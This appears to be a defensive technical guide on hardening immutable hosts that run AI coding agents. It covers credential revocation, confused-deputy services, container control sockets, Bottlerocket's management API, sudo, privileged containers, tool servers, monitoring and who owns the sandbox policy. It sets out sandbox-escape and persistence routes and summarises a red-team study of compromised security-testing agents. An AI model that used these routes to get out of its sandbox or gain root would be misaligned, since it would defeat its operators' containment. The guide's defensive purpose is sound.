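1. Stop the agent and disconnect the machine from the network, but leave it running if somebody needs to examine its memory.
2. From another computer, revoke every credential that the agent could read or use, starting with any that can create other credentials. Include the broker's token if the attacker may have reached the broker.
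3. Read the services' logs for new tokens, keys, accounts and automated jobs, and remove those the attacker added.
4. Remove the malicious package from the package proxy's storage. Otherwise the rebuilt machine may install it again.
5. Reinstall the host and restore only checked files.
6. Issue new credentials with fewer rights than the old ones, and restart the agent.

If the attacker misused the broker without copying its token, the administrator can cut off the agent's access to the broker and keep the token. She still has to check the logs for what the attacker did through the broker.

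How to revoke a secret depends on its type. For GitHub's command-line tool, the Nx advisory tells users to revoke the tool's access before logging in again, because logging in creates a new token but doesn't invalidate the old one. For an SSH key, the administrator has to remove the matching public key from every server that accepts it. The keys to a cryptocurrency wallet can't be revoked, so the owner has to move the money to a new wallet.

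The administrator should keep a list, stored off the machine, of where each credential works, what it permits and how to revoke it. If the host is compromised, she can then start revoking credentials within minutes, without first having to examine the host to find out which ones it held.

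## Tools and services with more privilege than the agent

A credential broker carries out the agent's requests with a token that the agent cannot read. Other programs on a host carry out requests with root privileges. An agent that can reach one of them may be able to change the host without exploiting any flaw.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own rights to carry out a request from someone with fewer rights. The programmer Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988, after an incident with a compiler on a shared computer. The compiler could write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the company's billing records were in the same directory. A user told the compiler to save its debugging output to the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the file. The user had no right to change that file, but the operating system checked only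 the compiler's rights.

Suppose the lab's administrator writes a backup service for the example machine. It runs as root and accepts requests through a socket, a local connection point that looks like a file. The agent can name any file, and the service puts a copy in the state directory. The administrator intended the service for project files, but a misled agent asks for the private key that the machine uses to prove its identity to people logging in. The service reads the key as root and saves a copy where the agent can read it.

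This is a sandbox escape, even though every component has worked as designed. The sandbox allows the connection, and the kernel allows root to read the key. The hash checks pass because the service is a genuine program and nobody has changed the image.

A more careful service would ask the kernel which account opened the connection and then read files with only that account's rights. This would protect the key, but it would not distinguish the agent from a malicious package in the same container, since both use the same account. The administrator gets more protection from a service that always copies one fixed directory. Callers then cannot choose which files it reads, provided that it ignores links the agent has placed in that directory.

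### The main routes on an immutable host

| Route | Rights it can give on the host | What the read-only image limits | Safer arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control socket of a container runtime that runs as root | Root (level 3) | Ordinary writes to /usr | Keep the socket out of the sandbox; use a rootless runtime |
| The host's management interface | Control of the settings, and often of the next image | Almost nothing, because the interface exists to change the system | Offer the agent a separate service for the few requests it needs |
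| sudo rules and setuid programs | Whatever the permitted program can do as root | Changes to the program's file, but not misuse of the program | Give the agent's account no sudo rights; stop its processes from gaining rights |
| Privileged container started by root | Nearly those of root | Ordinary writes to /usr | Grant the one device or capability the work requires |
| Shared host namespaces | Access to the host's network, processes or shared memory | Nothing | Give the container its own |
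| Tool servers and orchestrators outside the sandbox | Those of the account that runs them, or of a whole cluster | Only what it limits for that account | Use a separate account, identify callers and accept few kinds of request |

### Control sockets

Many container runtimes run as background services and take instructions through a control socket. Anyone who can write to the socket can start a container and choose which host directories to mount in it. If the runtime runs as root, they can mount any directory on the host. The containerd security guidelines therefore treat socket access as equivalent to root access and note that it bypasses sudo's logs. By default, containerd lets only the socket's owner and one group use it. The guidelines advise administrators to choose a group with no ordinary users and never to mount the socket in an unprivileged container.

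Developers are tempted to share the socket with an agent because many projects build and test containers. The read-only image would still block writes to /usr, but an attacker could use a new container to read every secret on the host or add a service to /etc.

containerd's developers count restricted socket access among the baseline requirements for a secure installation. If somebody abuses a host that breaches those requirements, they do not consider it a vulnerability in containerd, so no patch will follow. They put separate namespaces among their optional suggestions, and virtual machines for untrusted workloads in the last group of those. On a host for a coding agent, the virtual machine deserves a much higher place.

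Rootless Podman reduces the danger on the example machine because its control socket would belong to the agent's account. Sharing the socket with the agent's container would let an attacker reach level 2 instead of level 3. The attacker could still read the secrets stored in that account and alter its container images. Podman doesn't need a permanent background service, so the administrator can leave the socket switched off. If the agent has to build containers, it can run Podman inside its own container.

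systemd also accepts requests to start programs. It runs a separate manager for each active account, and whatever this manager starts is outside the sandbox of the program that asked. According to agent-sandbox's *Admin-Owned Sandbox Installation*, the documentation of a small project for running agents on shared computers, the kernel's Landlock feature cannot block connections to such sockets, at least up to Linux 6.11. A sandbox built on Landlock alone therefore leaves this route open. The project's other two sandboxing methods hide the directory that contains the socket, as a container normally does.

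### Bottlerocket's management interface

Administrators configure Bottlerocket through an API, which programs reach through a socket on the machine. AWS warns that write access to this socket gives full control of the system's configuration. That control includes defining host containers, which administrators use to manage the machine itself. Kubernetes and Amazon's container service ECS do not manage these containers, and Bottlerocket runs them in a separate copy of containerd. Making a host container "superpowered" effectively gives it root access to the host, according to Bottlerocket's *host-containers*.

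SELinux distinguishes three kinds of container on Bottlerocket:

| Container | Use of the API socket | SELinux |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Refused | Enforces strict rules, even if the container runs as root |
| Privileged, and the built-in control container | Allowed | Enforces somewhat looser rules |
| Superpowered, such as the admin container | Allowed | Logs forbidden actions without blocking them |

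A privileged container is more dangerous than AWS's demonstrations suggest. In one of them, SELinux stopped such a container from deleting part of a stored container image. But if the API socket is mounted in the container, the same SELinux rules let it use the API, which can start a superpowered container that SELinux doesn't limit. The API server is the deputy here, and the restrictions on a privileged container are reliable only if the socket isn't mounted in it.

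AWS makes an exception for superpowered containers because administrators need a way to repair a machine when the normal tools fail. It recommends reserving these powers for the admin container. Taken together, AWS's advice and Bottlerocket's *Host Containers* rank the ways of working on a host:

1. Run additional software in an ordinary container that Kubernetes or ECS manages.
2. Change settings through the control container, whose sessions AWS can record.
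3. Create another host container only for low-level work, such as a task that must start before Kubernetes does.
4. Use the admin container sparingly, for troubleshooting.

The control container is closer in privilege to the admin container than its much lower ranking suggests. As of version 1.30, every host container automatically receives the API socket, whether or not it is superpowered. Bottlerocket's warning that anyone who can enter one could affect the machine's "efficiency or stability" understates the risk, because that person could use the API to obtain root. Host containers also have storage that survives restarts, which an attacker could use to persist.

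An attacker who wants to make a lasting change to an immutable host has good reason to target the management interface, because nobody can edit the system files in place. On a rented machine, that interface can also be reached through the cloud account. AWS recommends opening the control container through Systems Manager, its remote management service, and the account's permissions determine who may do so. An agent with a cloud credential that grants this permission could gain administrator access to its own host over the internet. The administrator should therefore check the agent's cloud credentials for management rights as well as data access.

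### sudo and setuid programs

sudo lets chosen users run chosen commands with another account's rights, usually root's. It is itself a setuid program. A setuid program starts in conditions that its caller has prepared, including the environment variables and the current directory, so its author has to anticipate hostile values for all of them.

Brockmeier reports that Poettering considers setuid a mistake in the design of Unix. In 2023, after a flaw in the C library that most Linux programs use, Poettering urged general-purpose distributions to remove setuid programs. He prefers that the unprivileged program send a request to a privileged service. The system controls the conditions in which such a service starts, which removes one source of flaws. But the service can still be a confused deputy, as the backup service was, so its author also has to limit the requests it accepts.

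Some sandboxing tools are themselves setuid programs. agent-sandbox compares Firejail, which is setuid root, with Bubblewrap, which is not. It counts 18 published vulnerabilities in Firejail, 12 of which could let a local user become root, and four in Bubblewrap, none of which could. These counts partly reflect how thoroughly researchers have searched each program. Still, a flaw in a program that runs without root privileges usually cannot give anyone those privileges.

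The administrator can turn on the kernel's "no new privileges" setting for the agent's container, which makes the kernel ignore the setuid mark for every process in it. The setting does not help at level 2, where escaped code can start the host's own setuid programs. The administrator has to remove any of these the host does not need and give the agent's account no sudo rights. Even a sudo rule for a single harmless-looking command can be too broad, because many programs can be told to open other files or start other programs, and under sudo they do this as root.

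### Privileged containers and shared namespaces

Marking a container as privileged removes most of its restrictions and gives it access to the host's devices and every capability the runtime can grant. Kubernetes leaves this setting off by default, and AWS describes turning it on as "essentially equivalent to root on the host". On the example machine, a privileged container would be less powerful because rootless Podman cannot grant rights that the account running it does not have.

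People often use a privileged container to solve a small problem, such as access to one device. An administrator can instead grant access to that device alone, or grant a single capability. They should check what the capability covers, because Linux capabilities vary widely in how much power they grant. Poettering complains that CAP_SYS_ADMIN includes so many of root's powers that separating it from root is useless.

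A container can also share parts of the host's environment, such as its network or process list. A developer may share the host's network because a test fails without it, but this exposes the host's local services to the agent. Sharing the process list lets the agent see what other programs are running and, with enough rights, interfere with them. The containerd project states that such workloads "bypass container isolation by design".

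containerd's own optional services show what a shared network can expose. Its metrics page has no password. Its debugging service can reveal the runtime's memory, which may contain passwords for image registries, and has no access control if somebody gives it a network address. Both are off by default. A read-only image does not affect any of this, since the attacker only has to connect and read.

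In a Kubernetes cluster, an admission controller can refuse these arrangements by checking each request for a new container against the administrator's rules before the cluster accepts it. AWS recommends using one to block privileged containers and access to Bottlerocket's API socket, except where they are strictly necessary. The example machine has no cluster, so whether the agent's container gets such access depends entirely on the file that defines the container.

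### Tool servers and orchestrators

A tool server is a program that offers an agent functions such as querying a database or searching documents, often through MCP. Developers commonly run tool servers on the host, under their own accounts. If one of the functions reads files, the agent can use it to read files that the sandbox hides. The read-only image doesn't prevent this, because the server reads the files with the developer's rights.

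Some agent products also keep their orchestrator outside the sandbox. The orchestrator calls the model and sends commands into the sandbox, so it usually holds the API keys and can start new containers.

*Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 open-source agents that test the security of other systems. The assumed attacker controlled the system under test and wanted to take over the computer of the person running the agent. The attacker's code ran in the agent's working environment in 176 of 180 automated runs. In the other four, the model refused the whole task.

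The researchers then compromised the host through 10 of the 12 agents. Three of those ten had no sandbox. The study's other nine agents had one, and it failed in seven of them. For one of the seven, the study lists access to the host's network rather than the ability to run programs there. The tests used each product's default configuration with its optional protections turned on.

Pasquini and colleagues blame weak separation and excessive privilege. In some products, the orchestrator loaded programs or settings from a directory that the sandbox could write to. In others, it accepted commands over a shared network without checking who sent them. Neither problem requires a flaw in the kernel or the container runtime. An immutable host would not have prevented either one, because they involve application files and running services.

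The proportion of failures may not apply to coding agents, because the sample is small and security-testing tools get unusually broad rights, including access to the host's network. But coding agents also have orchestrators, shared directories and tool servers. The researchers advise designers to assume that the model will act maliciously and to limit what it can reach. They argue that this also limits the damage from mistakes, because a confused model can send the same harmful command as an attacker.

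On the example machine, the whole agent process runs inside the container, so no orchestrator outside the container carries out the agent's commands. If the administrator adds a tool server, she should run it under its own account, with only the rights it needs. The server should require a secret from its callers and treat any file from the state directory as data, never as a program or a configuration file.

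### Monitoring software

Monitoring software has to observe every process on the host, so it often needs the privileges that an immutable system withholds from containers. It also reads input that attackers can influence, such as file names and commands, and a flaw in how it processes that input could give an attacker the software's privileges.

By default, Bottlerocket refuses to start privileged containers on ECS machines, according to Bottlerocket's *ecs*. Trend Micro explains that its Container Security product cannot run there until the administrator allows them. The administrator has to change the setting on every machine. Because the setting covers the whole machine, Bottlerocket then no longer prevents any other task from running as a privileged container, and the administrator has to control who can start such tasks in some other way.

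OpenResty's *Disabling kernel lockdown on Bottlerocket systems* gives administrators instructions for turning lockdown off and restarting, because the agent program of OpenResty's XRay product loads its own kernel modules. This is a larger concession, and it reopens the route from level 3 to level 4.

AWS uses a less intrusive arrangement for GuardDuty, its own monitoring service. On Bottlerocket 1.62.1 and later, the monitoring program runs as a host container on ECS machines, according to AWS's *Managing GuardDuty security agent on Bottlerocket (Amazon ECS on Amazon EC2)*. It needs no kernel module of its own because it uses tracing features already in the kernel, according to AWS's *Prerequisites for ECS-EC2 Bottlerocket support*. AWS limits it to 10% of the machine's processor capacity and to between 128 MB and 1 GB of memory, depending on the machine's size.

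| Product | What the administrator has to accept | Who else could benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Trend Micro Container Security | Privileged containers on the machine | Anyone who can start a task there |
| OpenResty XRay | No kernel lockdown | Any attacker who becomes root |
| GuardDuty | A host container that AWS's management service installs | An attacker who takes over the monitor, if host containers still receive the API socket |

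GuardDuty's arrangement is the best of the three for a host that runs an agent, because it leaves lockdown and the ban on privileged containers in place. AWS makes both the operating system and the monitor, which other vendors cannot match. An administrator can reasonably give one reviewed monitor broad rights, since an unnoticed attack can continue for months. But the administrator should not turn off lockdown for it, because an attacker who controls the kernel could stop the monitor from detecting the attack.

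The example machine's administrator can avoid most of this conflict by building the monitor into the system image. The monitor then runs as a host service with the capabilities it needs, and the agent's container keeps all its restrictions. Code at levels 1 and 2 cannot change the monitor's program. However, updating the monitor requires a new image and a restart.

### Who owns the sandbox policy

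Anyone who can edit a sandbox's rules can loosen them instead of escaping. An administrator should therefore own the policy and keep it where the agent cannot write.

agent-sandbox shows how this works on a computer with many users. Root owns the policy file, and root also owns the scripts that apply it. The project's documentation points out that protecting the policy file alone would be useless, because an agent could change the script that reads it. Users can add restrictions of their own and make more data visible, but if they delete one of the administrator's prohibitions, the software restores it and prints a warning. The software reads their settings in a separate process and accepts only values it recognises, so a settings file cannot contain commands that alter the policy.

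The software also has to handle a damaged or missing policy file. If the administrator's file contains errors, agent-sandbox will not start, but if the file is missing, it falls back on the user's settings. On a conventional host, accidentally deleting the file could therefore remove the policy without anyone noticing. A read-only image prevents this if it includes the file.

Users of agent-sandbox can still choose the sandboxing method and how much of the home directory the agent sees. With Landlock, the weakest method, some of the project's other protections stop working. An administrator who adopts a tool like this should check which settings she controls.

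On the example machine, the administrator can put the container's definition and its seccomp filter in /usr. Changing either one then requires a new image, which leaves a record and gives a second person the chance to review the change. If the agent needs another network destination or directory, it can propose the change, but a person should make it, because the text that convinced the agent it needed more access may have come from an attacker.

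Ownership protects the policy only while the kernel is uncompromised. Red Hat tested OpenShell by attacking a container that had no other sandbox. OpenShell blocked an attempt to upload secrets, but an attack using Copy Fail compromised the host. OpenShell's supervisor and proxy run on the same kernel as the agent, so an attack like this could alter them in memory. When Red Hat ran the same setup inside a virtual machine, both attacks failed.

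### The example machine's update command

On the example machine, only root can run bootc to change the system image. The agent's account cannot, and it rarely has a reason to. If a timer checks for new images and installs them at night, the agent needs no access to updates.

The lab may nevertheless want the agent to start an update when it learns of an urgent flaw. A sudo rule for bootc that accepts any arguments would also let the agent switch the machine to a stranger's image. A small service with its own socket is safer. It runs as root and accepts only a few fixed requests, none of which contains a file name, an address or an option.

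| Request | Accept it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Report the current image and whether a newer one exists | Yes | It changes nothing |
| Download the newest image for the next restart | Yes, at most once an hour | The administrator's settings determine the source and the required signature |
| Restart into the new image | Only at set times, or after a person approves | Repeated restarts would stop the service |
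| Switch to an image from another source | No | Whoever built that image would control the machine |
| Return to the previous image | No | It may contain flaws that the new one fixes |
| Add a temporary writable layer over /usr | No | It would let root's programs change until the next restart |

agent-sandbox has a similar service for Slurm, a program that distributes jobs among the computers of a cluster. A proxy outside the sandbox checks every option in a request against a list and rejects the dangerous ones. It makes each job run in a sandbox again on the computer that receives it, and it lets the agent see and cancel only its own jobs. This works only if the agent cannot reach the real Slurm commands. Under Landlock it can, so it can bypass the proxy completely. The update service avoids this weakness because bootc itself requires root.

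The service should send a record of each request to another computer. It should refuse any request that is not in the table, even if the agent gives a convincing reason. An administrator who needs to switch images or roll back can log in and run bootc herself.

The agent may also be able to control updates by changing the file that defines the system image, if the lab keeps that file in a Git repository and the agent's token gives it write access. If a build server turns every accepted change into a signed image that the machines install automatically, an agent that can merge its own changes controls what runs as root on all twelve machines. The administrator should let the agent propose changes to that repository but require a person to merge them.
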